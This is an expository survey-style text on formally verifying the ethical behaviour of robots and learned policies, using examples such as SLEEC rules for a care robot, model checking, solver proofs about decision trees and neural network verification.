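In this logic, whatever follows from things that ought to be the case also ought to be the case. The first two lines therefore imply that the robot ought to place no order. The last two imply that it ought to place one. Each instruction is sensible, but together they produce a contradiction known as Chisholm's paradox.

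### Rules with "unless"

SLEEC rules (social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural) build the exceptions into the rule itself. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, describe a language for them that researchers developed with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists. A rule has this general form:

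when *event* then *response* within *time limit*, unless *condition* then *other response*

The event might be a fall. The conditions refer to "measures", values the robot can look up at any time, such as whether a person is nearby. An "otherwise" clause can supply a fallback if the robot misses the deadline. When several "unless" clauses apply, the last one prevails.

Getir Yaman and colleagues give the example of a firefighting drone. When its camera starts recording, the drone must sound an alarm. If a person is nearby, it must fly home instead, unless the temperature is above 35°C, in which case it need not respond at all. The last exception exists because such heat indicates a fire, which outweighs a bystander's privacy. But the rule uses air temperature, so on a very hot day it would let the drone film bystanders even when there is no fire. The rule is short enough that a person reading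 it could notice this problem.

Calinescu and colleagues wrote these two rules for their home robot, here put into ordinary English:

- When the smoke detector sounds, call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, in which case do not call for 4 minutes.

These two rules can conflict, even though each looks reasonable. Suppose a resident falls at 10:00 and does not assent to a call. The second rule forbids the robot to call before 10:04. If the smoke detector sounds at 10:01, the first rule requires a call by 10:03, which the second rule forbids.

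A model checker can find this conflict before anyone builds the robot. Software translates the rules into tock-CSP, a language for describing processes in which an event called "tock" marks the passing of one unit of time. The checker then searches for sequences of events in which two rules conflict. *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking* (2024) calls this a situational conflict because it arises only in particular circumstances. In the medical sensor network studied in *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026), one rule requires the system to notify a caregiver and another blocks the notification, so preventing harm conflicts with respecting the patient's autonomy and privacy.

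Calinescu and colleagues resolve the conflict between their rules by cutting the ban on calling from four minutes to one. This leaves the robot time to report a fire, but it also means that after a fall with no fire, the rule stops the robot from calling against the resident's wishes for only one minute. A further exception for smoke would have removed the conflict and kept the four-minute ban. The checker can detect that rules conflict, but people still have to decide which rule should give way.

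The same method detects redundant rules. One of the drone's rules requires an alarm when a person is nearby, and another requires the same alarm within two seconds. Any drone that obeys the second also obeys the first, so the first is redundant.

Comparing rules in pairs misses some faults, and *LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025) describes a tool that checks the whole set for two more kinds. The rules are insufficient if a system can obey them all and still do something undesirable, and too restrictive if they rule out something desirable. The rule about falls is too restrictive because the robot treats an unconscious person's silence as a refusal and does not call for help. Calinescu and colleagues add the condition that the person is responsive, so the robot needs a new capability, such as asking "Are you okay?" and checking for a reply. The tool can find a fault like this only if someone has specified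 that the robot must be able to summon help for an unresponsive person.

Once the rules are consistent, a model checker can compare them with a model of the robot. In an example by Calinescu and colleagues, the designers accidentally made the robot prioritize its current task. The person falls while the robot is fetching ingredients for a meal. The robot continues for three minutes before abandoning the task, takes two more minutes to obtain assent, and then calls a minute too late. The checker returns this sequence as a counterexample.

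Getir Yaman and colleagues chose tock-CSP because it supports checking both the rules against each other and an agent against the rules. In their view, first-order logic would readily support only the first check and temporal logic only the second. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* (2023) instead translates the rules into classical logic, so that a robot can also work out its obligations from them as it operates. With either translation, the designers have to take the results back to the lawyers and nurses, and *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (2025) reports that people without technical training find the counterexamples difficult to interpret.

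### An "ought" that depends on rewards

SLEEC rules suit definite events and deadlines, but an agent trained by reinforcement learning often faces uncertain outcomes and may be unable to guarantee that it will never do a particular thing. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore use Expected Act Utilitarianism, a deontic logic that includes probabilities.

Their main example is a drone that carries biohazardous material to a hospital across a small grid in high winds. Each move succeeds 70 per cent of the time. The drone receives 10 points at the hospital and loses 1 point everywhere else, so the best policy is to take the shortest route, which nearly always crosses a children's playground. The designers want the drone to avoid the playground, and write:

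⊗[drone s-stit: P≥0.75(not ◇ playground)]

The symbol ⊗ stands for "ought", and "stit" is short for "sees to it that". The formula means that the drone ought to follow a policy that ensures at least a 75 per cent probability of never entering the playground.

In this logic, an agent ought to see to it that something is the case if and only if every policy with the highest expected reward guarantees it. To check such a formula, a program finds the best policy, deletes every action outside that policy from the model, and passes the reduced model to a probabilistic model checker.

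The formula is false for the drone. Its best policy almost always crosses the playground, so in this logic the drone has no obligation to avoid it. This is a strange use of "ought". The faulty rewards in the previous section gave the care robot a point for reminding a resident who had refused a dose that was due. Every reward-maximising policy gives that reminder, so in this logic the robot ought to give it. A failed check is best read as evidence that the rewards do not match what the designers want, but a passed check does not show that they want the right thing.

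Shea-Blymyer and Abbas then change the drone's policy without changing its rewards. Their two more successful methods adjust the probability of each action in small steps.

| Policy | Expected reward | Probability of avoiding the playground |
|---|---|---|
| Best for reward | 142 | near 0 |
| Each step averages the direction that improves reward and the direction that improves avoidance | just under 110 | near 1 |
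| Each step improves avoidance if it is below 75 per cent, and otherwise improves reward | almost 120 | around 0.75 |

The designers can see from the table how much reward they give up for safety. Meeting the 75 per cent requirement reduces the expected reward by about 15 per cent, and going well beyond it takes away about another 7 per cent. If they had added a penalty for crossing the playground instead, they would have had to guess its size and then see how the drone behaved. But a threshold of 75 per cent allows one flight in four to cross the playground. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas chose the figure for the experiment, and think that in practice it should come from a risk analysis. The last method also produces a policy that hovers around the threshold, so the designers need to check that the final version meets the requirement.

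The logic handles broken duties by working out obligations again at each moment. In another version of the example, a checkpoint carries a high reward, so the drone ought to try to reach it on its next move. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas forced the drone north instead and confirmed that it then ought to return to the start to try again. The two obligations do not contradict each other because they hold at different times.

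The method can handle fairly large models. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas checked obligations in a model of the cart-pole task with 50,000 states and more than three million transitions, and each reported check took 20 to 25 seconds on an old laptop processor. The formulas were about the angle of the pole and the position of the cart, so this tested only speed. When several policies tie for best, the program considers just one, although the definition requires all of them to meet the obligation. The care robot's faulty rewards produce such a tie, because waiting beside a sleeping resident and calling a nurse for no reason both earn zero reward. The program could report that the robot ought to wait, depending on how it broke the tie.

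### What researchers have proved about hand-written agents

The strongest proofs about ethical choices concern agents with hand-written rules. In one early project, Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Slavkovik and a colleague gave an uncrewed aircraft four ranked principles. Harming people was the worst violation, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property. Other parts of the system labelled each possible plan with the principles it would violate.

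Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, describe a test in which an aircraft had to make an emergency landing. It could have up to four options: an empty field, an empty public road, a field with overhead power lines, and a field with people in it. A model checker examined every combination of available options (there are 15 if at least one is available). It confirmed, for example, that the aircraft would land on the road only if it had no empty field. The researchers also proved that the agent never carries out a plan it knows to be unethical when it has an ethical one, and that if it has no ethical plan, it chooses the least unethical one.

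*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) applied the approach to a robot that simulates the outcome of each possible action before choosing one. Winfield and colleagues had already tested the idea on small wheeled robots, some of which played people walking towards a hole. When one "person" was in danger, the robot saved it every time. When two were in danger, it saved at least one in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent.

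Model checking needs a finite number of states, so Dennis and colleagues rebuilt the scene as a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle and two people who might step towards it. They could not prove that nobody ever falls in, because the hole sometimes lies between the second person and the robot, and in this model she falls in with a probability of about 72 per cent. They did prove that if the robot believes that the first person is in danger and that it has a safe path to her, it never comes to believe that she has fallen in. The printed formula applies "always" only to the condition, the same bracketing error as in the emergency example, but the explanation beside it gives the stronger reading.

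They then checked the component that chooses actions on its own, without the grid. It had to choose among four abstract actions, each of which could have any combination of four outcomes: a person in the hole, the robot in the hole, a person in a collision, or the robot in a collision. This gave 16⁴, or 65,536, cases. In all of them, the component selected an action that it predicted would put a person in the hole only if it predicted the same for every other action.

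A second proof showed that the component selects an action that puts the robot in the hole only if every alternative would put a person or the robot in the hole or involve a person in a collision. The robot may therefore destroy itself to avoid bumping into someone. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language cannot express a ranking in which a disaster for the robot outweighs a minor inconvenience to a person. The language also ignores context and looks only one action ahead.

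Bremner, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, put the ethical reasoning in a separate layer that moderates what the rest of the robot does. They used Asimov's three laws of robotics as a test code, despite the laws' well-known shortcomings. They model-checked choices between two or three tasks, where under each law one task in a pair could be better than the other or the two could be equally good. They verified, for example, that the robot selects a task that violates the third law (self-protection) only if every other task violates the first or second law.

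With three tasks, there are at most 27 sets of comparisons for each law. Some are circular, with task A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A, so no task is the least bad. In a supplement, Bremner and colleagues give an informal proof that their comparisons cannot be circular, assuming that distances in the real world behave as expected.

These models are small, and all the proofs assume that the labels or predicted outcomes are correct. If the aircraft mistakes a crowded field for an empty one, it will land there and still satisfy the proved requirement. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026) report in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* that symbolic approaches are often easier to verify but that machine learning typically scales better. Learned rules are meant to combine these advantages. Their proofs should meet the standard set by the hand-written agents, which is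 that the agent must never choose a worse option when a better one is available, in every case the model covers.

### Does a specification make learning unnecessary?

Robbins's "catch" applies to specifications too. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* calls precise, consistent and complete requirements a prerequisite for verification. But if the care home could specify the right action in every situation, it could use that specification as the robot's program, and the robot would not need to learn anything.

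Contrary to the objection's premise, a specification does not have to be as complete as a policy, which must provide an action for every situation. A requirement can rule out some actions and leave the rest open. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly describes SLEEC rules as governing how a system responds to particular conditions rather than determining its overall objectives.

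Suppose the home requires the care robot to always call for help in an emergency and never remind a sleeping resident. The first requirement fixes the action in all eight emergency situations. The second leaves two possible actions in each of the four non-emergency situations where the resident is asleep. In the remaining four, the robot may take any of its three actions. Together, the requirements allow 2⁴ × 3⁴ = 1,296 of about 43 million possible policies. Nurses who are sure of both requirements may still be unsure which of the 1,296 policies they want, and a learner can help them choose.

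The objection holds for the eight emergencies, where the requirement leaves only one action, so the designers should write that rule themselves. The proof also offers no protection in the situations that the requirements leave open. One of the 1,296 policies never reminds anyone to take her tablets, and others remind a resident who has refused. The home can add requirements as it notices such cases, but Calinescu and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to know when a set of rules is sufficient. They quote Alan Turing's remark that nobody can write rules for every conceivable set of circumstances.

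### Whose ethics the proof is about

The proof that the care robot never reminds a sleeping resident did not show that the requirement was good. Dennis and Fisher acknowledge the same limit in their own work, where the check on Asimov's laws did not show that the laws matched the values of anyone affected.

One common answer is to have those people approve the rules before anyone builds the system. Dennis and Fisher consider this insufficient because of a smart home they helped program. The home was meant to follow the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that, among other things, forbids using a bad consequence as a means to a good one. They gave people's safety a value of 10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because it used electricity. Then they simulated a fire at night, when people needed the lights on to see their way out. Having the lights on was therefore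 a bad consequence used as a means to safety, so the principle prohibited it, and the home did not evacuate anyone.

Every part of that specification looks harmless. A resident could approve the doctrine and agree that electricity costs something without suspecting that together they would leave her in a burning house. In the simplified version that Dennis and Fisher print, another of the principle's conditions prohibits turning on the lights, because having them on is an intended consequence with a negative value. They do not mention this, which suggests that even experts can easily overlook what a short specification implies. The researchers who built the system could not agree on how to fix the problem. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a side effect of the lights being on rather than a means to the evacuation.

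The fault arose because the smart home applied the principle correctly, so proving that it had done so would not have exposed the fault. Dennis and Fisher therefore also recommend specifying the right action in a particular scenario and checking whether the system takes it. For the smart home, the requirement was that it always evacuates in a fire, day or night.

The question of who should write the rules and scenarios is still open. Charisi and colleagues suggest that regulators could set general standards, designers could add stricter ones, and users could enter their own preferences, but they find no clear method for combining these. Calinescu and colleagues involve a wide range of people in writing the rules and would cancel a project if those people could not agree. They regard cancellation as a good outcome, though a resident who would have welcomed the robot's help would go without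 it.

Scenarios make agreement easier to reach, because people who disagree about double effect can still agree that a house should be evacuated when it is on fire. Scenarios can also be used to check what an agent learns. Dennis and Fisher imagine a system that learns rules or priorities from its users, stores them as symbols, and repeatedly checks them against standard scenarios, raising an alert when a user's preferences seem contrary to standard ethics. A resident who wants to be woken at three in the morning to take her tablets might well trigger that alert, and someone would then have to decide whether to change her robot's rules or the standard.

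## Proving that learned rules meet a requirement

Whenever the care home changes the robot's rules or the standard, someone has to compare the two again. If the rules are simple, a program can do this in seconds and prove the result.

### Asking a solver for a violation

The program is called a solver. It takes a logical formula and searches for values of the variables that make the formula true. The procedure has four steps:

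1. Write the rules as a formula that links each situation to the robot's action.
2. Write the requirement as a formula and negate it, so that it describes a violation.
3. Ask the solver for a situation in which both formulas are true.
4. If the solver finds one, it is a counterexample. If the solver establishes that none exists, the rules meet the requirement in every situation the variables can describe.

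The policy that scored highest under the care robot's faulty rewards reminds the resident whenever she is awake and there is no emergency, and otherwise calls for help. Suppose the requirement is that the robot never reminds someone who has refused. The policy violates this requirement if "refused", "not asleep" and "not emergency" are all true. These conditions can all be true at once, so the solver returns that situation as a counterexample.

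The designers' own rules meet the requirement. They call for a reminder only if the resident has not refused, so a violation would require her both to have refused and not to have refused. The solver reports that no such situation exists, which amounts to a proof. Because the contradiction involves only one perception, the solver doesn't need to check all 16 situations, and it would finish about as quickly with 30 perceptions and more than a billion situations.

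A decision tree is even easier to check. Every situation ends in exactly one leaf, so a program can go through the leaves one at a time, skipping those whose action is harmless. For each leaf that gives a reminder, the program checks whether the tests on the path to that leaf rule out a refusal. A tree with 385 leaves needs at most 385 checks, and each leaf that fails is a rule that someone can read and repair.

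Rules about measurements, such as "speed is greater than 0", need an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which can also do arithmetic. Z3 is a popular one.

### A flaw in GenEth's driving principle

The same procedure can test a claim about GenEth, the program that learned a driving principle from six judged cases. Anderson and Anderson write that a principle can define a transitive relation over actions, which a system can use to sort its options and find the best. Transitive here means that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. They do not report checking this for the driving principle. The calculation below, which is not theirs, checks it using their five published clauses.

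A violation would consist of three actions, where the principle ranks x at least as high as y and y at least as high as z, but does not rank x as high as z. The scales in the six driving cases allow 1,125 different actions, and so about 1.4 billion ordered triples. A counterexample needs only two of the five duties. Let the scores for collision, autonomy and speed all be zero, and write each action as (lane-keeping, harm prevention):

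- a = (0, −2): the car carries on in its lane and leaves a person in serious danger.
- b = (−1, 2): the car swerves out of its lane and protects the person.
- c = (0, 2): the car brakes in its lane and protects the person.

When the other duties are equal, only three of the clauses can hold. An action ranks at least as high as another if it is better by 1 or more on lane-keeping (clause 1), better by 1 or more on harm prevention (clause 3), or worse by no more than 1 on either (clause 5).

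| Comparison | Difference in lane-keeping | Difference in harm prevention | A clause that holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| a against b | 1 | −4 | clause 1 |
| b against a | −1 | 4 | clause 3 |
| b against c | −1 | 0 | clause 5 |
| c against b | 1 | 0 | clause 1 |
| a against c | 0 | −4 | none |
| c against a | 0 | 4 | clause 3 |

The principle ranks a at least as high as b and b at least as high as c, but not a at least as high as c, so it is not transitive. This matters because a sorting program usually saves time by not comparing every pair. A program that compares only neighbours would leave the list a, b, c in that order, because each action ranks at least as high as the next, even though the worst action is at the top.

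The car could avoid that mistake by comparing every pair of actions and choosing one that no other action strictly beats. Such an action always exists, because the five clauses never produce a cycle of strict preferences. The car would then reject a, because c beats it. But if braking is impossible and the car can only carry on or swerve, a and b tie despite the largest difference in harm that the scale allows. The hand-written agents in earlier research provably never chose a worse option when they knew of a better one. GenEth's principle can't meet that standard here, because it does not rank b above a.

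Anderson and Anderson expected more cases to refine the principle, and an obvious one to add is this one, with the verdict that b is better than a. Clause 1 accepts the opposite verdict, so the learner has to tighten it while still covering the drifting driver of case 2. There are two smallest changes that would do this, and neither restores transitivity:

- The learner could require a lead of 2 on lane-keeping instead of 1. An action scoring (1, −2) then still ties with b, and b still ties with c, but (1, −2) ranks below c.
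- It could keep the lead of 1 and add the condition Δharm ≥ −3. An action scoring (0, −1) then still ties with b, and b with c, but (0, −1) ranks below c.

Clause 5 causes another failure, which no change to clause 1 can fix. For example, three actions might differ only in harm prevention, with scores of 0, 1 and 2. Clause 5 allows a loss of 1, so the action scoring 0 ranks as high as the one scoring 1, which ranks as high as the one scoring 2. But the clause does not allow a loss of 2, so the action scoring 0 does not rank as high as the one scoring 2.

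A principle of GenEth's form can still be transitive, for example "better on harm, or no worse on harm and no worse on lane-keeping." But GenEth's learner only ensures that the principle agrees with the judged cases, and a principle can agree with all of them without being transitive.

GenEth already has a help system that suggests what type of case might improve the principle. A solver could help refine it further by supplying exact cases where the current principle is known to go wrong, such as the choice between carrying on and swerving. The ethicists would judge these cases before the learner tries again. It is hard to predict whether the process would take ten verdicts or several hundred.

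### Single decisions and whole courses of action

The checks described so far each cover a single decision. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls this step-wise verification and contrasts it with multi-step verification, which checks whether a policy can lead to something unsafe over time. Step-wise tools are more mature, partly because they don't need a model of the environment.

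Rules can pass every step-wise check and still go wrong over an evening. Suppose the care home also requires that, after a refusal, the robot does not remind the resident again until the next dose is due. Whether the designers' rules meet this depends on how long "refused" stays true. If it lapses after a minute, the following can happen:

- 21:00: a dose is due and the resident is awake, so the robot reminds her.
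- 21:01: she refuses, so the robot waits.
- 21:02: "refused" has lapsed and the dose is still due, so the robot reminds her again.

Each action follows the rules, and the robot never reminds her while "refused" is true. To find the fault, a program needs a second formula that describes how each situation leads to the next. The solver then receives a separate copy of the variables for each minute, with formulas linking each copy to the next, and looks for a sequence that breaks the requirement.

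Someone has to write that model of the environment. A few equations can describe a bouncing ball, but a resident may fall asleep, change her mind or fall over. The designers have to decide which sequences of events are possible, and the proof covers only those.

### The proofs about VIPER's trees

Bastani and colleagues proved one property of each of four decision trees produced by VIPER. VIPER copied three of the trees from neural networks and the fourth, which brings a cart and pole to rest at their target, from an engineering controller. None of the proofs concerns ethics, but they show what a solver can handle.

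| Task | Nodes in the tree | Property proved | Time | Scope of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy Pong | 31 | never loses, after a repair | just under 5 seconds | simplified game |
| Cart-pole, cart moving right | 3 | pole stays up | 1.5 seconds | ten time steps, simplified physics |
| Cart-pole, cart at target | 3 | cart and pole settle at the target | 3.9 seconds | starting very close to the target, simplified physics |
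| Atari Pong | 769 | action does not change if measurements shift slightly | under 2.9 seconds per situation | five situations |

The toy version of Pong has a wall in place of the opponent, so the player only has to keep the ball from getting past the paddle. Five numbers describe the state of the game: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. A game can go on forever, and no solver can check infinitely many steps, so Bastani and colleagues used induction. The ball moves vertically by at least one unit per step on a screen 20 units high, so it can travel down and back in at most 40 steps. If every ball that starts in the upper half, wherever the paddle is, returns there without being missed, the same holds for every later trip, so the solver needed to check only one.

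The solver found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss it. The tree had played perfectly in test games despite this fault. After examining the counterexample by hand, the researchers found two repairs. One adds a question at the top of the tree that leads to a safer action in the faulty region, and the other makes the paddle one unit longer. With either repair, the solver proved that the player never loses.

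Lengthening the paddle makes the environment more forgiving without changing the policy. Similarly, a care home might give residents a call button in case the robot misjudges an emergency. The home would then have to add the button to the model before anyone could prove that the robot and button together were safe.

The cart-pole result is much weaker. The tree has a single question with two possible answers, push left or push right. Bastani and colleagues wanted to prove that the pole never drops below a certain height, but they had no repeating argument for this task, so they proved it only for the first ten of its 200 steps. They also replaced the true equations of motion with straight-line approximations, which are accurate only while the pole is nearly upright.

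The proof that the cart and pole settle at the target has no time limit. It uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity like energy that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else nearby, and always falling as the system moves. Any system that starts within 0.03 of the target on each of the four measurements must therefore end up there. All of these starting points fall within the same leaf of the tree, so the proof covers only that leaf's formula for the force on the cart.

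For the real Atari game, the researchers had no model of how the ball and the opposing paddle move, so they couldn't prove that the tree wins. They instead computed the robustness of single decisions, which is how far every measurement could shift before the tree chose a different action. A program finds this by measuring the distance from the current situation to the nearest leaf with another action. The distances ranged from 0.5 to 2.8 in the five situations tested. Robustness helps when sensors are slightly inaccurate, but it does not make an action right, since a care robot that always waits is perfectly robust even when someone needs help.

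### Checking neural policies directly

Bastani and colleagues also used Reluplex, a solver for neural networks, to measure the robustness of a network that played Pong. Reluplex took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds on four of the five situations and had not finished the fifth after an hour. Measuring the tree's robustness took under 2.9 seconds each time and gave far more precise results.

Networks are harder to check. In the most common design, each unit passes on its input if the input is positive and outputs zero otherwise, so a solver may have to consider both cases for every unit. A layer of 50 units has 2⁵⁰ combinations, or about a quadrillion, although most usually turn out to be irrelevant. Marzari and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases, and computer scientists doubt that one exists.

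However, the gap has probably narrowed since Reluplex appeared in 2017. Many newer tools calculate limits on the network's outputs for a whole range of inputs at once, instead of looking for an exact answer straight away. If the limits are too loose to settle the question, the tool divides the range and tries again. In the benchmarks that Marzari and colleagues report, which include cart-pole and a lunar landing, these tools consistently outperformed exact solvers as the number of checks grew. Neural policies can now be verified, at least for single decisions by fairly small networks.

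The difference is still large if designers want to know every situation in which a policy goes wrong. The leaf-by-leaf check of a tree lists these situations as it runs. For a network, an exact method took 6,352 seconds (about an hour and three-quarters) on a test called VCAS. An approximate method found 91 per cent of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds. Another found about the same share in 0.3 seconds, but it also labelled some safe situations as unsafe.

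For some problems, rules are no easier to check than a neural network. The care robot has only 16 situations, so a program can run either kind of policy in all of them and check the actions. *COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) applies the same idea to a much larger problem, ordering platelets for a blood bank. Platelets keep for only about five days, so ordering too many wastes them, but ordering too few endangers patients. Gross trained a network with three layers of 256 units to choose the size of each order, then checked its behaviour against a model of random daily demand.

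The program starts from one state of the stock and computes the network's order for it. It then adds every state that could follow, given the possible levels of demand, and repeats the process for each. Because the network always gives the same order in the same state, the program can ignore states that only other orders could lead to. This left 5,209 states to examine, compared with 1,684,220 in the full model. A probabilistic model checker then calculated that the bank has a 2.9 per cent chance of running out of platelets within 200 steps, or about 100 days at two steps per day.

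Gross's result did not require turning the network into rules or formulas. Charisi and colleagues had argued that developers need a symbolic representation of what a system learned before they can do this sort of verification. Gross's result suggests that a symbolic model of the environment can be enough if the states can be listed. If so, the case for learned rules as an aid to verification is weaker than it looks in the small examples that make up most of the published ones.

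Gross also checked the full model and found that the lowest achievable risk of running out is about three in ten billion, far below the network's risk. A program can calculate a safe policy directly from a model small enough to check in full, so training a network or learning rules needs some justification. Gross argues that finer-grained models soon become too large to check in full, while the reachable part stays manageable for longer. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) makes the same argument, since its model of intensive care is also small enough for existing tools to check in full.

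Even where both kinds of policy can be checked, rules are easier to repair. When the solver found the fault in the Pong tree, the researchers could find the bad decision and add a question above it. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the repair of faulty networks as an active research area, but says it has mostly dealt with classifiers, generative models and policies with discrete actions rather than robots in motion.

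### When rules become expensive to check

Rules are easy to check when each situation falls under one short rule, its conditions are simple comparisons, and the requirement concerns a single decision, though any of these assumptions can fail.

Adding predicates makes little difference to a leaf-by-leaf check, but each new predicate doubles the number of situations for a program that lists them. Predicates may also depend on each other. If "speaking" and "asleep" are separate perceptions, a solver may return a counterexample in which the resident is both. The designers then have to add a constraint that rules this out, and more such constraints can make the solver's search harder. A wrong constraint will also hide real violations, and this one would be wrong for residents who talk in their sleep.

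Verifying several trees combined takes more computation because the solver has to consider them together. If ten trees with 16 leaves each vote on an action, every situation falls into one leaf in each tree, so there are up to 16¹⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, combinations of leaves. The trees' conditions rule out most of these combinations, but the solver has to determine which ones.

*MoËT* (Vasic, Petrovic and colleagues, 2019) uses a weighted formula to pick one tree for each decision, instead of having the trees vote. The formula can draw sloping boundaries, which an ordinary tree can only approximate with steps. In a maze where the right move depends on which side of a diagonal the agent is on, VIPER needed nine nodes for a five-by-five grid and 21 for a ten-by-ten grid, while MoËT's policy needed three for either. Vasic and colleagues then repeated the ten-step cart-pole proof with the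 same simplified physics, and all their policies passed. Policies with two trees took 5.5 to 11.7 seconds to check, and those with eight took up to 336 seconds. The number of trees affected the time more than their depth did, so a policy with fewer nodes is not necessarily quicker to verify.

The number of cases also multiplies over long horizons. *VESPA* (2026) checks tree policies over a fixed number of steps by following whole sets of situations at once. It begins with a box, a range of values for every measurement, and cuts it along the tree's thresholds so that each piece lies within one leaf. It then moves each piece forward according to that leaf's action and cuts the results again. Testing whether a box touches the forbidden region is very fast, but a tree with 16 leaves could in the worst case cut every box into 16 pieces at each step, again producing 1.1 trillion after ten steps.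 Small boxes will usually be cut far less often. The repeating argument for toy Pong is valuable because it replaces an endless horizon with one of 40 steps.

Continuous movement makes proofs harder, whatever the policy. When a program tracks a set of possible positions through nonlinear equations of motion, it normally has to enclose the result in a simpler, slightly larger shape. The excess grows with each step, so the shape may eventually touch the forbidden region even though no real movement would. The program then can't prove whether the requirement is met. Manganaris and colleagues report that researchers have mostly demonstrated such methods on small simulated systems, such as quadrotors and simplified cars. The alternative is to divide the world into a finite grid, but they think it is unrealistic in most cases to assume that a grid can represent the world faithfully, and the number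 of cells grows very quickly.

Replacing a network with rules does not make the physical system easier to model. The cart-pole tree was very simple, but Bastani and colleagues still had to approximate the physics and limit the proof to ten steps. For a robot that helps someone out of a chair, the arm, the chair and the person would probably be much harder to model than the rules for pulling. Manganaris and colleagues expect the field to accept weaker, probabilistic guarantees in return for methods that work on realistic robots. A care home might then have to decide whether a guarantee of at most one slip in 100,000 lifts is good enough.

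### The tree and the network it came from

Most of these VIPER trees are copies of neural networks, but a proof about a tree is not reliable evidence about its network, because the two can behave differently. In the toy Pong experiment, the solver found a counterexample in the tree that was not present in the original network. Bastani and colleagues add in a footnote that they cannot know whether the network has other counterexamples of its own. A network can just as easily have a fault that its tree lacks, since the tree may not reproduce something harmful that the network does in a rare situation.

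Even a high rate of agreement between a tree and its network does not guarantee that a proof about one holds for the other. In Vasic and colleagues' cart-pole experiment, the best VIPER tree chose the same action as its network about 97 per cent of the time, and the combined trees more than 99 per cent. All of them earned the maximum reward. But these rates were measured in situations that arose in simulation, while a proof covers every situation in the model, including any where the tree and the network disagree.

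To extend the proof from the tree to the network, someone would have to prove that both choose the same action wherever the requirement applies. A solver can check this if both policies are written as formulas. Vasic and colleagues mention "Are the two models equivalent?" as a question designers could ask about their trees. But comparing a tree with a neural network brings back the difficulty that the tree was meant to avoid. It would then make more sense to check the network against the requirement directly.

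The proof is useful if the tree itself controls the robot, as Bastani and colleagues intend. The care home then has to accept any loss of performance from the copying.

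## What a proof about rules assumes about perception and the world

Even when readable rules control the robot, a proof about them covers only the predicates they use. It can establish that the robot never reminds anyone while "asleep" is true, but not that "asleep" is true whenever the resident is sleeping, which depends on the bed sensor and the program that interprets it. Orten's simulated robot received perceptions that were always clear-cut, and VIPER's Pong trees received positions and speeds that another program had already extracted from the screen. A robot in a real bedroom has to infer such facts from its sensor readings.

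### A verified rule with an imperfect detector

Suppose a home has 40 residents, each with a dose due at 10 p.m., and half of them are asleep by then. Nobody has refused and there is no emergency. The robot checks each resident once. Its detector reports a sleeping resident as awake 2 per cent of the time, and an awake resident as asleep 5 per cent of the time.

- The robot wakes 20 × 0.02 = 0.4 residents a night, or about 146 a year.
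- It fails to remind 20 × 0.05 = 1 awake resident a night, or 365 a year.

The robot follows its verified rule in all of these cases. Its log contains no violations because the log records the detector's output.

The same detector does much worse at two in the morning, when perhaps 39 of the 40 residents are asleep. If every resident had a dose due then, the robot would wake an average of 0.78 sleeping residents a night and correctly remind 0.95 awake ones. About 45 per cent of its reminders would wake someone, compared with 2 per cent at ten o'clock. A detector's error rate is therefore little help in predicting the robot's conduct unless one also knows when and where the home will use it.

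Repeated checks can make things worse. If the robot checks a sleeper every minute for an hour and the errors are independent, it has a 70 per cent chance of waking her (1 − 0.98⁶⁰). Requiring three "awake" readings in a row would reduce the chance of a false alarm in any three consecutive readings to eight in a million. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because the sensor may misread a resident who sleeps curled up at the edge of the mattress as awake all night.

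### Right actions from wrong concepts

Designers can measure errors like these by comparing the detector's reports with the truth. A less obvious fault can arise when they train the perception through the rules. In many neurosymbolic systems, a neural network turns an image into concepts such as "red light", and symbolic rules turn the concepts into an answer. Because labelling concepts is expensive, designers often supply only the correct answers and leave the network to find concepts that produce them. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) define a reasoning shortcut as a case where such a system uses incorrect concepts to reach accurate answers that comply with the rules.

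Their main example is a car that must stop if and only if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. Both conditions require the same action, so training doesn't penalize a network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights. There are four kinds of scene: clear, pedestrian only, red light only, and both. The network has to interpret a clear scene as clear, but it can interpret each of the others as any of the three non-clear kinds and still stop. That gives 3³ = 27 interpretations with perfect behaviour, only one of which is correct.

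The fault matters once somebody uses the concepts for another purpose. Marconato and colleagues imagine installing the network in an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency, and the ambulance drives at pedestrians. Even in the ordinary car, the explanation "I stopped because of a red light" correctly identifies the rule that applied but is false about what was on the road. A proof that the car always stops for pedestrians is equally misleading if "pedestrian" means whatever the network classifies as one.

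A care robot could develop the same fault. Its designers might train it on the rule "wait if the resident is asleep or has refused" and score it only on whether it waits. If it confuses the two conditions, nobody will notice until the home adds an exception that lets the robot wake a sleeping resident for a vital heart tablet. The robot will then pester residents who have refused, because it treats them as asleep.

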